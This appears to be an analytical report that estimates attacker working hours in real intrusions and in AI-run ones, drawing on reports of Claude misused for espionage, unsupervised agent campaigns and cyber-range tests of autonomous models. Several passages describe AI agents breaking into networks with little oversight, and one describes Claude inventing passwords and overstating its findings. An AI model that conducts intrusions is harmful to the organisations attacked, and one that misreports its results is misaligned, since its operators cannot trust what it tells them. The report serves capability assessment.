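- high: 109 + (60 × 8) = 589 hours, or 1.3%

The number and length of the visits are guesses, and the group deleted logs, so it may have come back far more often. But even if an operator had logged in for an hour every day for five years, the active time would be 1,825 hours, about 4% of the elapsed time.

The low estimate of labour allows one hour of outside work for each hour in the network, which gives 40 person-hours. The high estimate assumes two operators in every session and an analyst who spends a tenth of a full-time job on this victim:

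(2 × 589) + (0.1 × 10,429) = about 2,220 person-hours

Neither figure includes tools that the group built for use against many victims.

### Continuing espionage

Mandiant's *APT1* (2013) is the best public evidence of long campaigns that require many hours of work. It describes a Chinese espionage group that Mandiant calls APT1 and believes to be Unit 61398 of the People's Liberation Army. Mandiant found 141 organisations that the group had broken into since 2006. In the 91 cases with a known end, the group kept its access for an average of 356 days, and the longest case lasted 1,764 days.

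A few very long cases may have raised this mean, although Mandiant notes that lost early traces make many of its durations too short.

In the vast majority of cases, APT1 kept stealing data for as long as it had access, though it was not active in each network every day. It broke into one wholesale company in 2008 and, over the next two and a half years, repeatedly opened the email of several executives, including the chief executive. In another case, an intruder came back once a week for four weeks and took only the past week's email each time. More operators could not have finished that job sooner, because the victim's employees had not yet written most of the messages when the intrusion began.

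The amount of stolen data is weaker evidence of operator effort. APT1 took 6.5 terabytes of compressed files from one organisation over ten months. The transfer would have taken the full ten months at a steady 2 megabits per second, or about 30 days at 20 megabits per second, and software could have done nearly all of it.

#### What the session logs add

Mandiant also recorded APT1's operators opening 1,905 remote-desktop sessions between January 2011 and January 2013. The times resemble office hours. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *FireEye Backs Washington with New APT1 Data Linking Attacks to China*, 97.5% of the sessions were on weekdays in China. Three-quarters began between 8:00 and noon or between 14:00 and 18:00, and another 15% between 19:00 and 22:00. The Taipei Times (2013) reports that the hackers sometimes worked until midnight and the attacks occasionally stopped for two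 weeks for no clear reason.

This is good evidence of sustained work by the group, but it doesn't show how much time the operators spent on any one victim. The sessions were connections to relay servers, which the operators used to hide their location, and an operator could reach several victims from the same server.

A rough average is possible. If all 141 intrusions lasted 356 days and were spread over seven years, then the number under way at any time was

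(141 × 356) / 2,557 = about 20

The operators opened about 18 sessions a week, or roughly one a week for each of the 20 victims. That fits the weekly email thefts well, but this could be a coincidence, because Mandiant believes it saw only a small fraction of the group's activity and may have seen different fractions of the victims and the sessions. The number of known victims also grew from year to year, so 20 is probably too low for 2011 and 2012.

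The logs record when sessions started, but there is little evidence of how long they lasted. eWeek's *Chinese Military Group Identified in Attacks on U.S. Networks* describes a recording of one APT1 operator who struggled for more than an hour with a remote-control tool on a victim's server. An hour is therefore a reasonable guess for the length of a session, though a single recording can't show what was typical.

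#### The estimate for a 356-day campaign

The low estimate assumes that the operators gained control in 10 hours and then visited for an hour a week. The high estimate assumes that someone was in the network for eight hours on half of all weekdays, including the time it took to gain control. Mandiant's remark that the group was not active every day suggests that the true fraction was below one, but doesn't establish that it was half.

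- low: 10 + (51 × 1) = 61 hours, or 0.7% of 8,544 hours
- high: 0.5 × 2,034 = 1,017 hours, or 12%

On the same assumptions, the longest intrusion would have taken between 262 and 5,040 hours. The larger figure is about two and a half years of full-time work, even though intruders would still have been absent from the network 88% of the time.

Labour is harder to estimate because the group shared its staff among its victims. Mandiant inferred from the number of servers that APT1 had at least dozens of operators and potentially hundreds. The low estimate takes this as 24 operators and assumes 100 simultaneous victims, five times the number calculated from known cases. The high estimate takes it as 200 operators and only 20 victims:

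- low: (24 / 100) × 2,034 = about 490 person-hours per victim
- high: (200 / 20) × 2,034 = about 20,300 person-hours per victim

The high estimate combines the largest staff with the fewest victims, an unlikely pairing. But both estimates leave out the linguists, programmers, researchers and office staff who Mandiant believes must have supported the operators.

### Sabotage of industrial systems

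On 23 December 2015, attackers cut off electricity to 225,000 customers in Ukraine for several hours. Lee, Assante and Conway investigated the attack for the American electricity industry in *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid*. *NERC Report Highlights Lessons Learned from Ukraine Electric Utility Cyber Attack*, a summary of the findings by the law firm Hunton, says the attackers began studying the utility's systems about six months earlier, then launched a coordinated series of attacks within 30 minutes of one another.

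An account quoted by OODA Loop describes the same sequence, in which the attackers spent many months planning, studying the networks and stealing grid operators' login details before launching a synchronised assault. Ransomware can encrypt files in much the same way at any company, but an attacker who wants to cut the power presumably has to learn how a particular utility controls its equipment, and so has more reason to spend time in its network.

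The target study in Ukraine took place at least partly inside the victim's systems, so it counts towards active time whenever an operator was at the keyboard. But six months of reconnaissance could mean daily work or a short visit every week. The estimates cover both possibilities over 183 days, or 4,392 hours:

- low: 10 hours to gain control + 26 weekly visits of one hour + 1 hour for the attack = 37 hours, or 0.8%
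- high: one operator in the network throughout a 40-hour week = 1,046 hours, or 24%

For labour, the low estimate assumes that one person did the first 36 hours, that three people carried out the final attack, and that two people spent a month of 160 hours each on tools and rehearsal:

36 + (3 × 1) + (2 × 160) = 359 person-hours

The high estimate assumes a team of ten working full-time for six months, or about 10,460 person-hours. These team sizes are guesses, though several attacks within half an hour suggest that more than one person took part, unless the attackers had automated them.

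This case is weaker evidence of prolonged work than the APT1 case, because there is no public log of the operators' sessions. It more clearly shows a long period of learning before a very short attack. If the attackers had needed only the last half-hour, they would have been active for about 0.01% of the intrusion.

### Study, tools and deception outside the network

The theft of $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026 shows that deceiving people can make up much of a campaign. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea denied it. AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026) gives Binance's account. Greig's *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft* (2026) adds details of the interviews and the attackers' movements in the network.

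| Date | What the attackers did | Main kind of work |
|---|---|---|
| June | Infected a wallet developer's computer through a tampered tool and learned who worked on the wallet team | Target study |
| September | Interviewed another engineer for a fictitious job and had the engineer download an infected assignment | Deception |
| By 20 October | Used that engineer's computer and an internal AI tool to take over two wallet developers' computers | Inside the network |
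| 29 October | Started the theft from one of those computers, with login details stolen from the other developer | Inside the network |

Binance noticed the June infection, replaced the computer and changed the passwords, so the attackers may have had no access during the summer. EconoTimes' *SEAL Dates Binance Intrusion to September, About Eight Weeks Before Breach* (2026) reports that Security Alliance, a cryptocurrency security group, dates the attackers' access to September. Counting from June instead would at least double the elapsed time. It would also treat the events as one intrusion, when they may have been a failed intrusion, a period of preparation and a second intrusion.

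The first infection still helped the attackers, because they learned from it whose computers to target. In October they took over the computer of the same wallet developer they had infected in June.

Eight weeks is 1,344 hours. The theft lasted nearly four hours. Allowing one hour each for the September infection and the takeover on 20 October brings the active time to about six hours, or 0.4% of the total. An operator working in the network full-time would have spent 320 hours there, or 24%. The six-hour estimate is probably too low, because the attackers also replaced legitimate tools with malicious ones and removed traces of the first infection. However, some of the theft may have needed little attention, since the first transfers emptied five wallets of one currency in four minutes, which suggests a prepared script.

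The deception could easily have taken longer than six hours, the low estimate for the work inside Binance. Someone had to invent a company, find an engineer who wanted a new job and hold at least two interviews, and the engineer also met the supposed chief executive by video. One person working on this full time for two weeks would have spent 80 hours, more than 13 times the low estimate.

An estimate based only on a successful intrusion leaves out any hours the same people spent on failed attempts. Binance stopped 57 other attempts in 2026 that it linked to North Korea. If each had taken one person an eight-hour day, the total would be 456 person-hours. Different groups may have been behind these attempts, so not all of those hours should be added to the labour of the October theft.

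Early accounts of an intrusion can miss the preparation altogether. Binance's *Security Incident Update*, published the day after the theft, named one engineer's laptop as the suspected entry point. The account that covered events back to June came out four days later.

APT1 also spent time deceiving targets and building tools outside its victims' networks. When one recipient of a malicious email replied that it might not be genuine, someone in the group wrote back within 20 minutes to say that it was. The reply took almost no labour, but somebody had to be watching the inbox. Building tools took more work. Mandiant counted 42 families of backdoors that seemed to be the group's own, and found that its programmers had kept releasing new versions of one family for more than six years. They could use the same software against many victims, so the work per victim may have been small even if the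 programmers worked full-time.

### The four types side by side

The last column gives the average number of full-time staff on the campaign, calculated by dividing labour by the hours one full-time person could have worked over the same period.

| Type | Elapsed time | Active time | Active share | Labour (person-hours) | Full-time staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware, slow case | 57 days | 10 to 109 hours | 0.7% to 8% | 77 to 648 | 0.2 to 2 |
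| Access held in reserve | 5 years | 20 to 589 hours | 0.05% to 1.3% | 40 to 2,220 | Less than 0.01 to 0.2 |
| Continuing espionage | 356 days | 61 to 1,017 hours | 0.7% to 12% | 490 to 20,300 | 0.2 to 10 |
| Industrial sabotage | 183 days | 37 to 1,046 hours | 0.8% to 24% | 359 to 10,460 | 0.3 to 10 |

The high active shares depend on the assumption that nobody worked in shifts. A group that kept someone in the network around the clock could reach 100%. APT1 probably didn't do this, since only about 10% of its logged sessions fell outside the two office-hour blocks and the evening.

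The ranges for active time are widest for access held in reserve, where the high value is 29 times the low one, and sabotage, where it is 28 times. For espionage, it is 17 times. More precise session lengths would narrow these ranges, but the number of visits matters just as much. If an APT1 operator had spent two hours in each weekly session instead of one, the low estimate would rise from 61 to 112 hours. Adding two one-hour visits a week instead would raise it to 163 hours.

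### A check from simulated attacks on banks

Planned test attacks are a useful comparison because the team's size is known in advance. Under the European scheme TIBER-EU, specialists attack a bank's live systems with the bank's permission but without most of its staff knowing. The European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Guidance for Service Provider Procurement* (2025) requires a red team of at least three people to carry out the attack and a separate team of at least two to study the bank and the criminals or spies who might target it.

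The managers of both teams need at least five years' experience, and the other members at least two. A test takes several months, so the ECB warns that small teams can run short of people during holidays and that frequent staff changes can harm the test.

The framework for the tests, also from the ECB (2025), gives an indicative four to six weeks for the study of threats and targets. The European Commission (2025) requires the active attack phase of such tests to last at least 12 weeks. If the smallest permitted teams worked full-time, their labour would be:

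- target study: 2 people × 4 to 6 weeks × 40 hours = 320 to 480 person-hours
- attack phase: 3 people × 12 weeks × 40 hours = 1,440 person-hours
- total: 1,760 to 1,920 person-hours

The total assumes full-time work, because the rules set team sizes and minimum lengths but not hours. At half-time, it would be 880 to 960 hours. Larger banks may also need larger teams.

The full-time total is within the estimated ranges for espionage and sabotage, and is about three times the high estimate of 648 person-hours for ransomware. But a test includes at least three attack scenarios. Divided among three, the labour is 587 to 640 person-hours per scenario, close to the high ransomware estimate. This is some evidence that the estimates are of the right order of magnitude, though it doesn't show which end of a range is more accurate.

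These tests can overstate or understate the time a real attack takes. Testers have to avoid damaging live systems, agree their plans with the bank and document their results, which takes time that a criminal can save. But the bank also gives testers information about its systems, and can provide access when they need it to continue a scenario. The ECB notes that real attackers may have months to prepare and are free of the legal and ethical limits on testers, so four to six weeks may be a poor guide to how long a spy would study a bank.

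Active time in the 12-week phase is also hard to estimate from staffing alone. If the three testers always worked at the same time, they could be active for at most 480 of the phase's 2,016 hours, or 24%. If they worked one after another in shifts, the same labour could cover 1,440 hours, or 71%. Time spent on reports, tools or meetings would lower both figures.

### When calendar length misleads

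A campaign's calendar length overstates the work involved when the average number of full-time staff is below one. The average is below one across the whole estimated range for access held in reserve, and at the low estimates for every other type. Typically, one operator works with long idle periods. Someone who takes 10 hours to gain control of a network and then returns for an hour a week has done less than eight full days of work after a year.

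When attackers pause, the gap between elapsed time and working time grows. Infosecurity Magazine reports that after Mandiant exposed APT1, about 150 days passed before activity returned to its earlier level. If the group had kept its access to a network but done no work there during those 150 days, a 356-day campaign would have lasted 506 days, and the low estimate of its active share would have fallen from 0.7% to 0.5%.

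A campaign's duration understates the effort involved when many operators work in parallel. In January 2011, APT1 broke into at least 17 new victims while it continued stealing from earlier ones. If gaining control of each new victim took 10 to 109 hours, the 17 would have required 170 to 1,853 hours that month, or the work of one to ten full-time operators. An investigator at one of those companies would have seen, on average, only a seventeenth of this work.

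Labour and elapsed time can also differ within a single campaign. The European rules let testers run their scenarios either in sequence or at the same time. If each of three scenarios takes 480 person-hours, three testers could work together and finish one every four weeks, or each could spend all 12 weeks on a separate scenario. Each scenario takes the same labour either way, but lasts three times as long in the second arrangement.

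More people can shorten a campaign only if the work can be done in parallel. Ten people could search ten file servers at once, but extra staff would not have let APT1 collect email before it was sent. The Binance attackers had to learn who worked on the wallet team before they could choose whose computers to take over. A long campaign may therefore have a large staff that can do little to shorten it.

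## Running time and human attention in AI-run intrusions

When a person works inside a victim's network, every hour of work takes an hour of human attention. An AI agent, which is an AI model connected to software tools, can run a command, read the result and choose its next step with nobody at the keyboard. Its work falls between hands-on-keyboard activity and a fixed routine such as a file transfer. In intrusions that use agents, running time (how long the agents work) and human attention (how long people spend instructing them and checking their results) therefore need to be measured separately.

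Agents' running time can overlap, as labour can, so the total can exceed the elapsed time. Ten agents working in parallel for three hours do 30 agent-hours of work.

### An espionage campaign run through Claude

In mid-September 2025, the AI company Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its model Claude to attack roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. A handful of the intrusions succeeded. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), people chose the targets, and software the group had written broke each attack into small tasks for several copies of Claude. These copies looked for weaknesses, tried stolen passwords and sorted through stolen data. At certain points Claude wrote up its findings, and a person decided whether to go on.

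Anthropic gives times for two examples:

| Work | Claude's running time | Human attention |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a weakness, breaking in and exploring | 1 to 4 hours | 2 to 10 minutes |
| Copying a database and sorting its contents | 2 to 6 hours | 5 to 20 minutes |
| Both together | 3 to 10 hours | 7 to 30 minutes |

If short reviews followed short runs and long reviews followed long runs, human attention was about 4% to 5% of running time. If a long review could follow a short run, the figure might be as high as 17%.

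Anthropic's estimate of the human share for the whole campaign is higher, at 10% to 20% of total effort. If effort means hours, ten hours of running time would correspond to about one to two and a half hours of human work, and the 30 minutes of review would be less than half of that. The rest could be time spent setting up the campaign and choosing targets. But Anthropic doesn't define effort, and the estimate may be a share of tasks instead of hours.

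The running times are also hard to compare with an operator's active time. Some of the work in the first example, such as writing the code for the break-in, didn't have to be done inside the victim's network, so the active time may be shorter than the running time. But at the busiest moments Claude made several requests a second, far more than a person could, so an hour of running time may include work that would take a person many hours.

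### How the campaign kept its place from day to day

Claude kept track of the campaign over sessions spread across several days, so the operators didn't have to reconstruct earlier progress by hand. Much of this continuity came from outside the model. The group's software recorded how far each attack had got and combined results from different sessions. Claude also kept structured notes on the services it had found, the passwords it had collected and the data it had taken, and a new session could start from those notes.

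Each copy of Claude therefore needed to stay focused on only one task at a time, while the notes and surrounding software held the larger plan. A human team works in much the same way when one shift leaves notes for the next.

Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes invented results. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The operators had to check everything, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. An invented password wastes little time if someone tries it straight away, but if it goes into the notes unchecked, every later session starts with a false picture of the network.

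Anthropic doesn't report how long the group kept its access to any victim. It found signs that the operators passed access on to other teams for sustained work once they had collected what they wanted. If so, the hours in the table cover only the first part of longer intrusions, and Anthropic could not time the rest because it sees only what people do with Claude.

### The Mexican government breaches

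Gambit Security, an Israeli start-up, investigated a hacker who used Claude against Mexican government networks from late December 2025 to mid-February 2026. VPN Central's *AI-assisted breach hit nine Mexican government agencies, report says* lists the main counts from Gambit's technical report of 10 April 2026:

| Measure | Count |
|---|---|
| Organisations breached | 9 |
| Live sessions on the victims' systems | 34 |
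| Prompts from the hacker | 1,088 |
| Commands that AI ran | 5,317 |

SC Media reports that two of the victims, Mexico's tax authority and its national electoral institute, dismissed the reported breach. However, in *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government*, Schneier quotes a news story in which Anthropic confirmed that it had looked into Gambit's claims and banned the accounts involved.

The published counts don't include the length of the sessions, so the active time depends on an assumption. The campaign lasted about 50 days, or 1,200 hours. If the sessions didn't overlap, the possibilities are:

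| Average session | Active time | Active share | AI commands per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 34 hours | 3% | 156 |
| 4 hours | 136 hours | 11% | 39 |
| 8 hours | 272 hours | 23% | 20 |

The number of commands doesn't show which row is closest, because an agent could easily run 156 commands in an hour, or only 20 if it spent most of that time reading files or waiting for the hacker. Gambit may also have counted sessions differently from this report. Still, an average of fewer than four sessions per organisation suggests that the hacker worked intermittently in each network.

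The hacker supervised Claude much more closely than the Chinese group did. Claude ran about five commands for every prompt, and the average session had 32 prompts. If reading the last result and writing the next prompt took between one and five minutes, the 1,088 prompts took 18 to 91 hours. That is 6% to 32% of a full-time job over the 50 days, spread over nine organisations.

AI also took over a lot of reading. The hacker used OpenAI's models to analyse data from 305 internal servers, and the campaign produced 2,597 structured reports. At ten minutes per report, a person would have needed about 430 hours, or nearly 11 weeks of full-time work. In an ordinary espionage campaign, analysts outside the network would do this work.

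### Newer cases

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. In several cases, groups of agents worked for hours or days at a time with little supervision, exploring networks, breaking in and stealing data. The attackers used Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not the more capable Fable and Mythos models.

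Some of the intrusions took only hours or days. Criminals whom Anthropic links to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, went from one developer's stolen token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. In another of their attacks, AI agents did nearly all the work of collecting more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 companies in about 34 hours. A different criminal attacked roughly 30 AI companies in about four days, repeating one method with small changes.

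In a month-long campaign using stolen access to AI models, a French-speaking activist tracked 42 targets and broke into at least 14. If one person did all the work at 40 hours a week, the average was about four hours per target, or 12 per successful break-in. The estimates for Conti were 77 person-hours per attack and 430 per victim. The activist may well have worked longer weeks, but also spent part of the month building a search engine for the stolen data.

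A Chinese-speaking group that targeted about 50 organisations kept lists of targets, passwords and standing instructions between working sessions, much as the 2025 group had done. It also ran 13 agents on a schedule with no one supervising them, but these agents gathered publicly accessible material, so they are poor evidence that AI can run an intrusion unattended.

The second case more closely resembles the waiting periods in a long intrusion. A Russian espionage group scheduled jobs that renewed its stolen access and copied new files from victims' cloud storage. The jobs maintained access without human attention, which is much of what spies need between visits. But a scheduled job only repeats its instructions at set times, and a person still made each decision about whom to target.

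Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they probably overstate how independently most criminals' agents work. More autonomy didn't necessarily mean more damage, since a person directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins.

### The Last Ones

Humans and AI shared the work in the cases above, and outsiders can only estimate how much each did. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, avoids this problem by using cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising or testing attacks and defence. AISI gives the agent a goal, and the agent works without human help.

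AISI's best-known range is The Last Ones, an attack on a company network with about 20 machines. It has 32 steps, and the AI Security Institute estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete them. Results from the spring of 2026 were:

| Model | Complete attacks |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 or 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |

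The first version of Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second to complete one of AISI's multi-step attacks, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. gentic.news reports two successes for GPT-5.5, while *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports three. Ten attempts are too few for a difference of one to matter much, because three successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

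AISI's figure of 20 hours is close to the hands-on time some real intrusions seem to have taken. The highest estimates for the Hive and Lunar Spider intrusions were 17 and 18 hours. The comparison is rough, because AISI's figure is for an expert following a known route through a weakly defended network, while the operators in the real intrusions lost time to mistakes and dead ends.

The range was also easier than a real network in ways that hours don't measure. AISI had planted a route for the models to find. No defenders were looking for the models, and they weren't penalized for setting off alarms, so they could try one thing after another until something worked.

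### Zero Energy

By December 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) had a much harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the range has stronger security and no planted route. The models received only a goal, which was to take control of the Windows systems in the research part of the network.

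Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports the typical times and costs for three OpenAI models:

| Model | Successes | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | Not applicable | Not applicable |

A technical fault unrelated to the model cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve successes in a row are fairly strong evidence that it is reliable on this range. If its true success rate were below 78%, it would have had less than a 5% chance of succeeding in all twelve runs.

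The two successful models formed ideas about how the systems worked, designed experiments to test those ideas, and built or repaired their own tools, because working through a list of familiar techniques was not enough. AISI had not seen this in its earlier ranges. The student attackers in the Chalmers experiments succeeded less often at this kind of work, but the Astra models could not have finished without it.

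#### What the hours mean

GPT-6 Astra worked toward one goal for 42.6 hours or more in half of its completed runs, equivalent to more than five eight-hour working days for a person. The runs required no human attention while in progress, and the models were active for close to 100% of the elapsed time because nothing in the range required them to wait.

These hours don't measure human work, so they can't be read as a time horizon. AISI hasn't been able to quantify precisely how much harder Zero Energy is than The Last Ones. Running time also fell by almost two-thirds from one model to the next on the same task. A better model may finish sooner, and a long run can indicate difficulty as much as the ability to keep working.

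The headline of Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, uses the fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes, about a third of the median. Other coverage contrasted five hours of AI work with five months of human work. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that AISI spent those five months designing, building and securing the range, not attacking it.

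#### How the range differed from a real target

Zero Energy had automated security software but no security team, so neither a person nor another AI responded to what the models did. The median run lasted 15.4 hours, and in a real company someone might have disconnected a machine or reset a password after the first few hours. The test can't show whether defenders would have noticed the intrusion, or how well the models would have coped with their response.

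The models began without any login details, but a configuration error also let them reach internal systems that they should have had to break into first. Thesis9 compares their starting position to that of an attacker who already has a foothold. The median of 15.4 hours therefore leaves out some or all of the work of getting in. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

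The goal was also narrow. A run ended when the model recovered a particular administrator's password data, which a tester can check at once. The models didn't have to find valuable documents, copy them out or stay in the network afterwards. A clear goal also makes an agent less likely to mistake failure for success. On Zero Energy the password data was either right or wrong, whereas the Chinese group's operators had to check Claude's reports of important discoveries.

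The effects of other differences are harder to judge. The network was small, with no cloud systems or real users, so there were fewer ways in but also less to search. AISI had switched off one of the Windows security features for technical reasons, and the models ran without the safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use. But AISI considers the results a lower bound, because a larger budget, better supporting software or a human guide could improve them.

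### From the first machine to the third

AISI's published success rates show whether a model finished. RangeBench, a separate benchmark introduced in *RangeFactory* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), measures how far agents get after the first break-in. It consists of 1,148 small, automatically built networks. Each contains three vulnerable machines in a row, and an agent must go through each machine to reach the next.

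They tested three Chinese models and one from OpenAI, and told the agents which services to attack and which known weaknesses they had:

| Model | Took over the first machine | Took over all three | Share of those with the first that finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 73.8% | 55.7% | 75.5% |
| GLM-5.2 | 62.8% | 41.2% | 65.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 57.8% | 36.2% | 62.6% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 44.3% | 23.5% | 53.0% |

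Between a quarter and almost half of the runs that got a foothold failed later on. For Kimi-K3, Jiang and colleagues also report that 64.2% of runs reached the second machine. About 87% of the runs that had the first machine went on to take the second, and about 87% of those went on to take the third. The model lost roughly the same fraction of runs at each move, so total losses grew as it went deeper even though its performance per move did not get worse.

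Without the list of weaknesses, the results were much worse. Kimi-K3 completed 20.1% of the attacks with only a map of the network, and 15.4% with only an entry address and a goal. Finding what to attack was therefore a bigger obstacle for it than moving between machines.

Part of the drop may come from the one-hour limit on each run, since running out of time counted as a failure. In the largest networks, which had about 50 visible machines, the median run took 60 minutes for GLM-5.2 and nearly 64 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. About half or more of those runs must have reached the limit, and some might have succeeded with another hour. GPT-5.6-Luna, by contrast, often stopped well before the limit, with a median run of 27 minutes.

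RangeBench's one-hour limit makes it a poor guide to longer attacks. If AISI had stopped its Zero Energy runs after an hour, GPT-6.2 Astra would have scored zero, since even its fastest run took more than five hours. RangeBench didn't include the Astra models, so the two sets of results don't show whether stronger models have fewer runs fail between machines or whether longer runs give any model more chances to recover.

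### Work with the waiting removed

All these tests cover only the active part of an intrusion, so they are good evidence about that work. On Zero Energy, a model explored an unfamiliar network, dealt with failures and reached its goal without help. It worked for longer than the estimated active time of some two-month intrusions.

A real intruder might have to spread the same work out. If an agent did GPT-6.2 Astra's median 15.4 hours of work in weekly one-hour visits, as in the low estimate for APT1, it would need 16 visits over 15 weeks and would be active for about 0.6% of that time. It would also have to resume work 15 times, each time after other people had spent a week using and changing the network.

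An attacker has little reason to keep an agent running between visits. Zero Energy runs cost about $10 to $11 an hour. At that rate, two months of continuous running would cost about $15,000, while 30 hours of active work would cost little more than $300. However, an attacker who switches the agent off depends on its notes when it starts again.

There is some evidence that agents can pick up unfinished work. The Chinese group's sessions in 2025 resumed over several days. In a test described in RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, one AI model built on another model's progress, which saved time and money. RAND also argues that future tests should include active defenders. Defenders would make a resumed attack harder, because they might have closed off the earlier route.

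Agents remove some of the waiting in ordinary intrusions. For example, an attacker with enough computing power doesn't need to wait for a free operator. But human approval can add new delays. Suppose an agent needs a decision at two points, each at a random time of day, and its supervisor works one eight-hour shift every day. The supervisor is off duty two-thirds of the time, and the average wait during those hours is eight hours, so the expected delay is more than five hours per decision. Two ten-minute approvals could add almost 11 hours to an attack that needs ten hours of running time.

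Testing how a long gap affects an AI agent wouldn't necessarily take long. The agent's state doesn't change while it is switched off, so a month without activity affects it only through changes in the network. A tester could stop the agent halfway through a cyber range, change some passwords, replace a few machines, and restart it from its notes the same afternoon. Comparing those runs with uninterrupted ones would show how much the changes hinder the agent.

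Waiting for the right moment is harder to simulate. Volt Typhoon was holding its access for a crisis, so it apparently had to keep judging whether to act, and waiting was nearly always correct. Zero Energy did not require that judgment, because an agent was always right to go ahead. To test patience, a range would have to present an agent with many events that gave it no reason to attack, and count attacking too soon as a failure.

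## How much coherence a long campaign requires

An AI agent could be switched off for most of a long intrusion. It doesn't tire or forget while it is off, and it reads the same notes after two weeks as after two minutes. This is the main argument that calendar length overstates the coherence an AI attacker needs. A timer can cover some of the waits, as it did during the SUNBURST backdoor's first two weeks in each network. Saved notes can let an agent resume a campaign in a new session, as they did for the Chinese group that used Claude in 2025.

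Criminals already run long intrusions that nobody follows from beginning to end. In the 35-day intrusion that passed from the broker ToyMaker to the Cactus group, neither had to keep track of its own part for more than about 12 days. An AI attacker that worked the same way wouldn't need to stay coherent for 35 days.

### What can go wrong during a wait

Even if an agent's notes are intact, the network they describe may have changed. How much this matters depends on the victim. In one LockBit case, stolen passwords still worked when the intruder returned after 18 days. Binance's attackers probably lost their access after the June 2026 infection, but what they had learned about the wallet team was still useful in October.

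Notes can also be wrong from the start, as when Claude invented passwords in the 2025 campaign. A mistaken belief about which server holds the valuable data is worse than a false password, because it may never produce an error. Human intruders have trouble with notes too, as in the Lunar Spider case, where they lost access to their own.

Agents seem to have become better at keeping track of long work. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests with budgets of up to 50 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Earlier models gained little from large budgets because they lost track of what they had done, recovered poorly from failures and planned badly. Models from November 2025 could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual budget, and raising the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens let them solve about another 8% of the tasks.

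A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so AISI gave the models a compaction tool that let them track more of their history within that limit. Continuing from a condensed record was much like resuming work from notes, as a human operator would, except that the models' target hadn't changed in the meantime. AISI could not say exactly how much of the improvement came from the models rather than the surrounding software.

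Watching a network takes judgement as well as memory, and the evidence on AI models' judgement is mixed. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, recently added tasks that software can't easily score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newer models had improved at designing evaluations, from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the bar".

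Checking on a long computation is closer to a waiting intruder's job than complex coding is. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of such checks but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs finished models. At that success rate for checks, an agent would be very unlikely to last for months if every mistake ended the campaign. But a mistake in most checks is less serious, because the agent can look again the next day.

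An intruder who holds access for a crisis, as Volt Typhoon did, must repeatedly decide not to act. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of wrongly deciding to act each time it reviews the situation. Its chance of holding back for five years is 16% with daily reviews and 94% with monthly reviews. The risk grows with the number of decisions, so a longer wait is riskier unless the agent reviews the situation less often. An attacker could also leave the decision to a person. AISI's cyber ranges have not tested this kind of restraint.

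### When the work itself is long

Hard targets can need far more than a few dozen hours of active work. The high estimates for espionage and sabotage were both above 1,000 hours, so the task would still be very long without the waiting.

Total active time can also overstate how much coherence a campaign requires. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. APT1's weekly email thefts fit that description, because a mistake in one week need not affect the next. METR's example of a truly long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what came before. Learning how a particular power company controls its equipment is more like that kind of debugging.

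Coherence matters most during the hours when later work depends on earlier work. Incident timelines rarely show which hours these were, so the calculations below treat all active time as a single task. As a result, they probably underestimate what the agent can do.

### How long a task models can complete

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours at 50% success on METR's largely software tasks. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and now doubles about every 3.6 months. The 27-hour figure comes from a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, while METR considered any figure above 16 hours on its older set unreliable.

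A 27-hour horizon refers to the time a person would need for the task. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, METR notes. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks of that length, so an agent can consistently succeed at some and consistently fail at others. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at around a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

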